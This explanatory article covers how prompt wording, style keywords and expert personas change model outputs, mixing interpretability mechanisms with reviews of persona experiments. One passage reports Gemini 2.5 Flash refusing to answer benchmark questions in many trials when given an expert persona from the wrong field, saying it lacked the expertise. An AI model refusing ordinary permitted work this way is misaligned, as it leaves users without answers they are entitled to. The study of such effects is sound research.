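# How prompt wording and persona instructions shape language model outputs, and the mechanistic explanations

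## How does a prompt change what a model writes?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is all the text it receives before it writes its answer. The wording of the prompt affects the answer, sometimes through words that have little to do with the question. Users add style keywords, which specify a manner or name a source ("in the style of a legal brief"), and persona instructions, which give the model a role ("You are a tax lawyer"). Some users mention that the matter is important to their career. Researchers study the effects of such additions by comparing a model's outputs under different wordings. Other research, in the field of mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain the outputs by examining the computations inside the model that produce them.

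### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which may be words, word fragments or special characters. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so the model runs once for each token in its answer.

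Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor for each token:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Because the prompt comes before the answer, it appears to the right of the bar in every factor for the answer's tokens. Changing the probabilities of continuations by changing the text before them is called conditioning, and all effects of a prompt's wording work this way.

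The table shows how the probabilities of the answer's first word might differ when a model is asked "Why is the sky blue?" on its own and when the same question follows the words "Explain to a child". The numbers are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token.

| First word of the answer | Plain question (invented) | After "Explain to a child" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 46% | 12% |
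| Sunlight | 22% | 15% |
| Rayleigh | 9% | 1% |
| Imagine | 1% | 21% |
| You | 1% | 14% |
| All other tokens | 21% | 37% |

The model then uses the first word, along with the text before it, to predict the second. After "Imagine", it is likely to continue with a comparison to a ball or a wave, and unlikely to give a formula. A formula becomes likely, and such a comparison unlikely, if the first word is "Rayleigh", the name of the physicist associated with light scattering. A small shift at the start can therefore lead to two quite different paragraphs.

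If the software always takes the most probable token, the answer to the plain question in this example starts with "The" and the answer to the other starts with "Imagine". If it draws at random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and different prompts can produce answers that start alike. With the invented figures, at least 9% of pairs of answers, one from each prompt, would start with the same word. A single answer to each prompt is therefore poor evidence of the effect of wording, and a fair comparison needs many answers to each.

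### From the prompt to the next token

The probabilities come from a neural network, usually a transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the decoder-only transformer as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. The details below come from public designs.

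In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly completed it with "Austin".

First, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), uses 4,096 numbers per token. At this stage the vector for "capital" is the same whether the sentence is about Texas or banking.

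The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Gaperon), each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head assigns a share to that position and to every earlier one, and the shares add up to one. The head multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, averages the results according to the shares, and adds the average to the vector at the current position. This is how information about "Dallas" can reach the position of the final "is". The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. According to Ferrando and colleagues, it can be read as a large set of pattern detectors, each of which adds a particular vector when its pattern is present.

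Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it. The vector at each position is therefore a running total:

final vector = token's first vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later papers credit this view to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a standard transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. If the word "child" early in a prompt affects the tenth word of the answer, its influence has to travel through these vectors, so researchers can look for it there.

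The next token depends on the final vector at the last position. Attention runs only backwards, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt. One more matrix turns its vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Because the scores appear in an exponent, small changes in them matter. If the score of "Austin" rises by 1 and the other scores stay the same, the odds of "Austin" grow by a factor of about 2.7.

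All the matrices in this account are the model's weights, which are set during training and are the same for every prompt. A prompt changes the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer and position as it processes a particular text. "Explain to a child" adds a few tokens, and attention heads at later positions draw on them, which changes the last vector. The effect lasts only as long as the phrase remains in the text.

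### From text predictor to assistant

How a model responds to a prompt depends on its weights, which are first shaped in pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text well requires more than grammar. To continue a forum discussion, for example, a model has to represent who is writing and what they want, so it also uses the prompt as evidence about the source of the text.

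A base model continues a document and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026) shows this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar of 2009, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Lambert adds that a base model asked for the capital of France might respond with further questions about Germany and Italy.

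Developers can make a model act somewhat like an assistant by prompting alone. Askell and colleagues (2021), cited by Marks and colleagues, placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model itself was unchanged and still predicting text, but the most probable continuation was now a helpful reply.

Post-training changes the model's weights. Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good example answers token by token. The objective is the same as in pre-training, but usually only the model's predictions of the answers are scored. Preference fine-tuning makes the kinds of whole responses that people prefer more likely, which mainly affects style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Post-training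 gives the model a default persona, which is a consistent set of traits, knowledge and manner. Marks and colleagues call this persona the Assistant and distinguish it from the network that generates its text.

Post-training also establishes the layout of a conversation. Developers often put their own instructions in a system prompt, which comes before anything the user types. Lambert gives the example of a system prompt for a friendly chatbot that answers everything in the style of a pirate, followed by a user's question about how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. Software joins the two messages into a single sequence of tokens, with markers at the start and end of each. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's message, and the model continues from there.

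The system prompt thus enters the model the same way as the question about Dallas. The architecture has no separate input for a developer's instructions, so if a model gives them priority over the user's words, it learned to do so in training. Because the system prompt comes first and attention runs backwards, every later position, including each word of the answer as the model produces it, can draw on the system prompt.

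### Directions, features and steering

An activation is hard to interpret directly. Most single neurons, each of which is one number inside an MLP, respond to several things that seem unrelated, so researchers have looked for larger patterns instead.

A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation, and its strength varies with some property of the text, such as flattery or formality. To measure that strength, a researcher multiplies each number in the pattern by the matching number in the activation and adds up the products. The approach assumes that a model represents a concept by adding a vector, which is larger when more of the concept is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) finds good support for this assumption for some concepts, but at least some models do not represent every concept this way.

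Here, a feature is a direction found by a method that breaks activations into many parts, few of which are active at once. For example, a feature might be active on text about Texas and inactive on nearly everything else. Some authors use the word more loosely for any property that a model represents.

The usual method is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes in an activation and learns to rebuild it as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People or other models then label each feature by reading the passages where it is most active. The rebuilt activation is only approximate, and the error can be serious. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with ones rebuilt from a set of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as a model pre-trained with a tenth of the computation.

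The text used to train an autoencoder also affects which features it learns. Marks and colleagues point out that autoencoders trained on a base model typically still work on the post-trained version, which suggests that post-training keeps much of the earlier set of concepts. But Sharkey and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on ordinary documents generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations have one.

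Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations, or removing one, while the model is writing. Like prompting, it leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes the activations directly, whereas a prompt affects them only through tokens and the computations that follow from them. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Templeton and colleagues with features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features are active on passages in which people show the trait, and adding one to the activations made the Assistant show it too. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, can also be used for steering.

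### Correlation and causal tests

A direction may track a behaviour without helping to produce it. For example, a direction that is strong whenever a model writes formal letters may help make the letters formal, or it may only reflect that the prompt began with "Dear Sir". Researchers usually find such directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A probe measures correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that it can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervention.

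In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation and observes the effect on the output. For example, if a model still writes formal letters after the researcher removes a direction associated with formality, that direction probably did not cause the formality, although another part of the network may have compensated for its removal. In activation patching, a common technique, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", copies one activation from that run into a run on "the capital of France is", and checks whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that activation carries information about which country the prompt names. The test cannot locate information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

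Lindsey and colleagues applied tests of this kind to the Dallas prompt. Their analysis suggested that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then combines Texas with "capital" to reach Austin, and that it also uses a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that prepare the model to name a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare it to name a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". There would be no reason to expect that result if the Texas features were merely correlated with the word "Austin".

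Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. They traced the steps in a simplified replacement of the model, then tested them on the real one. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Some swaps, which replaced Texas with something other than an American state, worked only with a stronger intervention. A strong enough intervention can put a network into an internal state that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it responds to a prompt.

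## Why do style keywords and quality descriptors change the output?

Much of what people know about style keywords and quality descriptors comes from image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. In 2021, hobbyists began to combine two published neural networks, VQGAN and CLIP, in free online notebooks. They soon noticed that adding a phrase unrelated to a picture's subject could change the picture a great deal. A favourite was "trending on Artstation", which refers to a website where artists from the games and entertainment industries show their work.

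An early guide, Unlimited Dream Co.'s *Writing good VQGAN+CLIP prompts part one*, shows the effect on the prompt "A stone temple". The writer kept the random starting point the same, so only the words differed. Adding "Trending on Artstation" made the picture painterly, with a lot of cyan, red and purple, and introduced monks that the prompt had not mentioned. Adding "Unreal Engine", the name of a program that renders video games, produced a wide-angled scene that looked like 3D graphics. Liu and Chilton (2022), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, credit tweets such as one about "unreal engine" by the programmer Aran Komatsuzaki with spreading the habit of writing prompts as "X in the style of Y".

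Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, spent the last three months of 2021 making 885 images with VQGAN+CLIP and following its users on Twitter. He sorted the parts of their prompts into six types:

- subject terms, such as "a landscape"
- style modifiers, such as "oil painting" or an artist's name
- image prompts, which are pictures that serve as a target
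- quality boosters, such as "masterpiece", "award-winning" and "trending on artstation"
- repeating terms, as in "a very very very very beautiful landscape"
- magic terms, which are remote from the subject and add surprise, such as "control the soul"

*What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) also found a separate group of words about awards and popularity in 72,980 prompts for Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator. But Oppenlaender points out that quality boosters and style modifiers overlap. Many users added "by Greg Rutkowski" to get pictures rich in texture and detail, not because they wanted the illustrator's style. The overlap comes from the training data.

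### Captions, encoders and guidance

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a vector. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Training adjusted both encoders so that the dot product of an image's vector and a text's vector (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is high if the text accompanied the image and low otherwise.

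The notebooks used this dot product as a score. Starting from noise, they changed a VQGAN-generated picture step by step to raise its score against the prompt.

Text accompanying images on the web often names the artist, software or website, though it seldom lists everything in the image. *VQGAN+CLIP Keyword Modifier Comparison*, by the image-generation service NightCafe, uses this to explain why keywords change the output. Images with "Unreal Engine" in their captions tend to look like scenes from a video game, so a picture that looks like a game scene better matches a prompt containing those words. In the training data, "Trending on Artstation", a phrase of praise, accompanied a particular kind of image, much of it science fiction and concept art. NightCafe also tried 126 keywords on one picture of a skeleton astronaut. "Futuristic", "mystical" and "dream" hardly changed it, and the company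 suggests that such words may be too broad to be associated with any one look.

Some failures support the same explanation. Mola is a vividly coloured Latin American folk art and also the name of a fish. When Liu and Chilton asked for pictures in the mola style, all of them came out mostly blue, and many of the subjects had merged with fish. They suspect that the many animals in VQGAN's training images contributed. "Dark academia", a gothic fashion on social media, produced green-haired cartoon characters, possibly because of the anime series *My Hero Academia*. Oppenlaender reports that the painter Zdzisław Beksiński never titled his works, which left a gap in the captions, and that early systems struggled to place a requested subject in a picture in his style.

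Diffusion models, which soon replaced VQGAN+CLIP, use captions more directly. In training, the developer adds random noise to a captioned image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. To make a new picture, software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The network receives the caption through a text encoder. In OpenAI's *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), this encoder is a transformer that produces one vector per token, and every attention layer of the image network can use those vectors.

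Developers then amplify the caption's influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During part of the training, the developer replaces some captions with an empty text (20% of them in GLIDE), so that the same network also learns to predict noise without a caption. At each step of generation the network makes both predictions, and the software combines them:

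guided prediction = prediction without the prompt + s × (prediction with the prompt − prediction without the prompt)

In symbols, this is ε̂(x | c) = ε(x | ∅) + s × (ε(x | c) − ε(x | ∅)), where x is the noisy image, c is the prompt, ∅ is the empty text and s is the guidance scale. When s is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and a larger s moves it further from the prediction without the prompt. For example, if one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.5.

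If the network's predictions were exact, guidance would generate each image x with probability roughly proportional to P(x) × P(c | x)^s, where P(c | x) is the probability that the image has caption c and s is the guidance scale. The exponent can turn a moderate association into a very strong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that polished digital paintings make up 10% of all images but 50% of those with "trending on Artstation" in the caption. At a scale of 1, half of the generated pictures would be polished digital paintings. At a scale of 2 the share would be 90%, and at 3 almost 99%. Real networks only approximate this, and Ho and Salimans note that the guided predictions need not correspond to any classifier. They also found that as the scale rises, individual images get better but the set of images becomes less varied.

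### How much did the keywords help?

Liu and Chilton ran the first large study of these prompts, using 5,493 VQGAN+CLIP images that covered 51 subjects and 51 styles. In each of their five experiments, two people with a background in art or design judged the images. One experiment combined 12 subjects and 12 styles with nine phrasings, such as "love in the style of abstract art" and "an abstract painting of love". No phrasing did significantly better or worse than the others, and Liu and Chilton advise users to concentrate on the subject and style words. This result is weak because the two judges agreed on which images stood out about as often as chance would predict, so they were unlikely to detect a real difference between phrasings. They agreed on 71.3% of the images, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.0013.

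Changing the random starting point while keeping the prompt fixed did make a significant difference, although agreement was again low (kappa = 0.13). Liu and Chilton therefore recommend making three to nine pictures before judging a prompt. Many of the comparisons users shared online had only one picture per keyword.

In two further experiments, style and subject keywords worked best when they named something with a recognisable look. The judges rated how well pictures in 51 styles represented each style, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ink wash painting scored highest. Dadaism, an art movement whose ideas are hard to recognise from colour and line alone, averaged 1.42. Styles from before the modern period averaged 3.11 and internet styles 2.41. When Liu and Chilton combined 51 subjects with 31 styles, concrete subjects such as an ocean or a house did better than abstract ones such as progress (a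 correlation of 0.62).

Unlike Liu and Chilton, Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022) tested praise in *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*. They used Stable Diffusion and the 100 keywords that its users typed most often. Crowd workers saw two groups of four pictures, made from the same description but different keywords, and chose the more attractive group without seeing the keywords. A search program then combined and altered the best keyword sets, and the process continued until workers had compared 56 sets. The table gives average ranks, where 56 is the best possible.

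| Keywords added to the description | Average rank, 60 descriptions used in the search | Average rank, 12 new descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| The 15 most popular | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Best set found in the search | 43.6 | 38.0 |

Keywords improved the images, but the most popular ones were far from the best. The most influential keyword was "colorful background", which describes the picture. "Trending on artstation" belonged to the best set but mattered less than its popularity would suggest. These results are ranks, so they give the order of the keyword sets but not the size of the improvement.

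Ratings by ordinary users also point to a modest effect. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found a correlation of 0.197 between the length of a prompt and the rating of its image, so length accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Most of the words associated with the highest average image ratings were artists' names. Users who write long prompts may also choose better subjects, which may explain part of the correlation.

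### Image models trained on rewritten captions

The phrase "trending on Artstation" quickly became less popular in image prompts. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) compares prompts from 2022 and 2023. In mid-2022 the phrase was among the ten most frequent additions to prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. By autumn 2023 it had left the top ten. "White background" was then first, and "8k" and "cinematic" were still second and third. McCormack and colleagues write that early versions of Stable Diffusion needed such phrases to produce good images, but the most recent releases did not. Fashion probably contributed to their use too, because the first guides to Stable Diffusion had recommended them. A phrase's frequency reflects what users believed or copied, which may differ from what worked.

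These phrases may also have less effect now because training captions have changed. *i1* (2026), which describes an open recipe for training an image generator, reports that most text-to-image models now learn from synthetic captions, which another model writes from the image. Such a caption can mention an oil painting or soft light from a window. But the image doesn't show whether it was trending on a website, so that phrase should be rare in the new captions, and the image model has little chance to associate it with a look. Some of the old association may survive, because developers often take the text encoder from a model that learned from ordinary web text.

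*i1* reports that image models trained on long captions are stronger overall but can do worse on short prompts, so a language model first expands a short prompt into a descriptive paragraph. In such a system, the language model may rephrase or drop a word like "masterpiece" before the prompt reaches the image generator.

Current advice from Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, fits this account. The company tells users to describe the finished image and leave out quality tags such as "masterpiece". For FLUX.2, released in November 2025, it still recommends style keywords with visible effects, including the names of particular cameras. Style keywords therefore still appear to matter, while pure praise probably matters much less than it did in 2022. This advice covers only one family of models, and a vendor's advice is weaker evidence than a blind comparison like the one by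 Pavlichenko and Ustalov.

### From captions to sources of text

Language models have no captions, but the text they learn from carries similar clues. A textbook and a forum post on the same question differ in vocabulary and layout, and also in how often they are right. As the first section explained, Marks and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text uses the prompt as evidence about who is writing. A phrase in the prompt could therefore change the answer by changing which kind of source the text appears to come from. This hypothesis can be written as a formula:

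P(answer | prompt) = sum over all sources z of P(answer | prompt, z) × P(z | prompt)

The first factor is the probability that a source of kind z would give this answer. The second, P(z | prompt), is the probability that the prompt comes from that kind of source. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(z), the share of such sources before the model processes the prompt, times P(prompt | z), the probability that such a source would write those words.

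This example uses invented figures. There are only two kinds of source, careful writers and casual ones, and the prompt contains a phrase that careful writers use much more often.

| | Careful sources | Casual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Share before the phrase | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the phrase | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Product of the two | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Share after the phrase | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |

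The share after the phrase is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.009), or about 0.69. Expected accuracy rises accordingly:

before: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53

after: 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71

The phrase helps only because it is 20 times as probable in careful sources as in casual ones, since it contains no information about the question. A phrase equally common in both would leave accuracy at 0.53, even if it were full of praise. A phrase ten times as common in casual sources, as advertising language might be, would lower accuracy to about 0.50. No phrase of this kind can raise accuracy above 0.8, because that is the accuracy of careful sources.

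Unlike image generators, chat models ordinarily generate text without a step like classifier-free guidance, so nothing multiplies the effect of a phrase after the model has computed its probabilities. On this hypothesis, praise in a prompt should affect text less than it affected images generated in 2022.

### Evidence for source inference, and its gaps

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) used a similar formula in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain why a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept that shapes the whole text, and a model must infer that concept from the words so far to predict the document well. Examples in a prompt then work because they reveal the concept.

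Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised data. They also trained small networks on artificial text with known hidden concepts, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt. Networks trained on text from a single concept did not. Learning also failed when the prompt used a concept absent from training, which suggests that a prompt can select among the concepts a model has learned but cannot create a new one. These results come from small networks and invented languages, and the hidden concepts had nothing to do with quality.

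Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested quality more directly. They automatically scored segments of the pre-training text, for example for offensive language, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment according to its score. When prompted with the "good" marker after training, the model produced undesirable text much less often than a model with ordinary pre-training, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The experiment shows that a quality label in a prompt can improve the output if training has linked the label to the quality of the text that follows. The word "excellent" has no such reliable link, because on the web it appears in book reviews, hotel advertisements and spam.

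The hypothesis is hard to test on large commercial models because developers rarely publish their training data. Without the data, one can invent a source to fit almost any result. If "world-class" improves the answers, one can say that careful writers use the term, and if it makes them worse, that it comes from advertisements. A proper test would first estimate from the training data how often each kind of source uses the term, and then predict the change in accuracy.

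Some effects of wording also fit the formula badly. Small changes in punctuation or layout can alter a model's accuracy, as a later section describes, but it is not obvious which source a different separator between question and answer would indicate. The formula does not describe a mechanism either. A network might produce the same probabilities through thousands of separate associations between words, without representing a source internally. To find out whether it represents one, researchers would have to intervene on its activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Dallas prompt.

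Post-training makes good answers more probable for every prompt, which in the example would mean a larger share of careful sources at the start. If that share is already 0.95, the same phrase raises expected accuracy only from 0.785 to 0.799. This could help explain why newer image models need fewer quality boosters, since, as Oppenlaender notes, their developers increasingly take human taste into account. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions. A model that keeps to 100 words on request may have learned this from example answers that did so, and does not need to infer a source.

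### Words that specify and words that praise

A user might add "in 100 words" or "excellent" to a prompt to get a better answer, but the two affect different parts of the formula. A length limit changes P(answer | prompt, z) for every source z, because a 300-word answer becomes improbable whoever is writing. "Excellent" rules out almost no specific answers, so any effect it has comes mainly through P(z | prompt), as weak evidence about the source.

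A simple way to tell the difference is to imagine two people with different tastes checking the answer against the prompt.

| Words in the prompt | What the two people could check |
|---|---|
| "in 100 words" | The length |
| "for a reader who has never studied law" | Whether the text explains its legal terms |
| "in the style of a legal brief" | Headings, citations and the form of the argument |
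| "highly detailed" | How much detail there is, but not whether it is the right detail |
| "excellent", "world-class" | Nothing definite |

A style keyword such as "in the style of a legal brief" also works by implying a source, but it narrows the possibilities to one distinctive kind of document. "Highly detailed" falls between a style keyword and a quality descriptor because it describes something visible. It was the most frequent addition in the 2022 collection of Stable Diffusion prompts that McCormack and colleagues examined.

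Evidence from image models mostly favours specific descriptions over general praise. In Pavlichenko and Ustalov's study, "colorful background" mattered more than the popular praise words. For image editing, Black Forest Labs advises against "Make it better" and "Make it more professional", and gives "Age this portrait by 30 years" as a good instruction. A person who asks a language model for an excellent report usually has specific qualities in mind, such as a source for every figure or an answer to the main objection. The model can act on those if the prompt names them, but if the prompt says only "excellent", the model relies on whatever training has associated with the word.

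## Does telling a model that it is an expert make it more accurate?

In tests on questions with a known answer, telling a chat model that it is an expert gives little or no reliable gain in accuracy, and personas that claim little knowledge often lower it. The weak effect of expert personas is unexpected if models infer from the prompt who is writing, as the previous section described. In that case, "You are a world-class expert in physics" should be one of the most useful phrases a user can add, because it states the source of the answer, which a quality descriptor such as "excellent" only hints at.

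The practice is almost as old as ChatGPT. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger et al., 2025) mentions a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that told users to start with "Act as a" and a role. Some early research was encouraging. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) lists two early papers among the positive results. In *ExpertPrompting* (Xu et al., 2023), a model first writes a description of the ideal expert for each question. The other paper, by Kong and colleagues (2024), studied role-play and reasoning, and its roles included a coin for a task about coin flips.

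Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. According to *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026), they found that a persona in the system prompt did not improve accuracy and that the effect of any particular persona was largely unpredictable. Weak methods may explain part of the conflict between studies. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without naming the version, and at least three did not test a prompt without a persona for comparison.

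### The Wharton experiment

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested expert and low-knowledge personas on six OpenAI and Google models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65% and skilled non-experts with full web access score 34%. From MMLU-Pro, they took 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, each with ten options.

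The study compared twelve prompts. One had no persona, and eight described the model as a world-class expert in a field, from physics to history. The other three gave it a persona with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Each model answered each question 25 times with each prompt, for a total of 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

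On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. Oddly, the only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points.

On MMLU-Pro, Basil and colleagues found that expert personas did not significantly improve accuracy for five of the six models, and they counted nine significant drops. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, where all five expert personas they report improved accuracy, the engineering expert by 8.9 points, while the toddler and layperson personas lowered it. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary for managers, adds that the toddler persona consistently lowered accuracy, but the layperson persona's effect depended on the model.

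Basil and colleagues treat both gains as quirks of particular models. Chance may have contributed, because an experiment with dozens of comparisons will usually produce a few significant results even if nothing has an effect. The experiment could also easily have missed a true gain of two or three points, because its intervals were wide. The interval around the 8.9-point gain runs from 3.3 to 14.8 points. The system prompt already told the models that they were "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured the effect of adding an expert label to a prompt that already praised them.

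Matching the expert persona to the question did not help either. On GPQA Diamond, a physics expert persona did no better than the baseline on physics questions. But when given an expert persona from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

A persona can also make a model much more or less accurate on a single question, even when it has little effect on average. A user who tries a persona on one question may therefore see a large improvement that would disappear when averaged over a hundred questions.

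### What should a persona do?

A model that does worse as a toddler is arguably doing what the user asked. To judge such results, one needs a standard for what a persona ought to do, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues propose one with three requirements:

- A relevant expert persona should help, or at least do no harm.
- An irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference.
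- A relevant attribute, such as level of education, should move performance in the expected direction.

They turn each requirement into a number. For a task T:

expertise advantage = accuracy on T with the matching expert − accuracy on T with no persona

robustness = the lowest value, over a group of irrelevant personas, of (accuracy with that persona − accuracy with no persona)

fidelity = Kendall's τ between the expected and the observed order of the personas

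The first should be zero or more, the second zero, and the third positive. Without ties, Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the expected order minus the share in the opposite order. Six levels of education make 15 pairs, so if 12 are in the expected order and 3 are in the opposite order, τ is (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.6.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied these measures to nine open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Expert personas met the first requirement on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, but mostly because they made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks and getting worse on none when told it was an expert in a focused area, such as abstract algebra. When told it was an expert in a still narrower area, Gemma-2-27b got worse on 22% of tasks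 and improved on 11%.

Only the focused and the very narrow expert personas produced a significant gain when averaged over all models and tasks. Another model wrote these personas after processing the question, so a persona such as "expert in Minoan civilization" also gives the answering model a hint about the topic, which may explain part of the gain.

The models often failed the second requirement. A name or a favourite colour significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, in the worst case by almost 30 points. The measure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it uses the worst result from twelve names or six colours, and chance alone would make the worst of twelve show a drop in accuracy. But a regression that does not select the worst case also showed a significant average drop. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes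 helped only the two with at least 70 billion parameters.

Accuracy rose slightly with the stated level of expertise. Each extra level of education raised it by 0.7 points on average, each extra level of specialisation by 0.8, and each step closer to the field of the question by 0.2.

By this standard, the toddler persona's poor results in the Wharton experiment count as faithful role-play. They are still a problem for developers who choose a persona for its tone, because a chatbot that plays a cheerful teenager to seem friendly may also answer questions as a teenager would.

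### The reported fall on MMLU

Hu and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, report more harm from expert personas than the Wharton group did. They tested six open-weight models, five of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version, a label such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens.

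These figures appear to come from Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 71.7% without a persona in the paper's main comparison. That comparison shows how much the fall depends on the model:

| Model | No persona | Expert chosen for the subject | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
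| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |

Some of the larger drops in accuracy look like a problem with the test, possibly with how it was scored. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing, when given a "helpful assistant" persona, which Hu and colleagues used for subjects that had no expert persona. Software scored the models by taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D they gave the highest probability, rather than having them write an answer. A prompt that makes one letter more probable regardless of the question could produce a score like 21.8% without affecting what the model would write in a normal reply.

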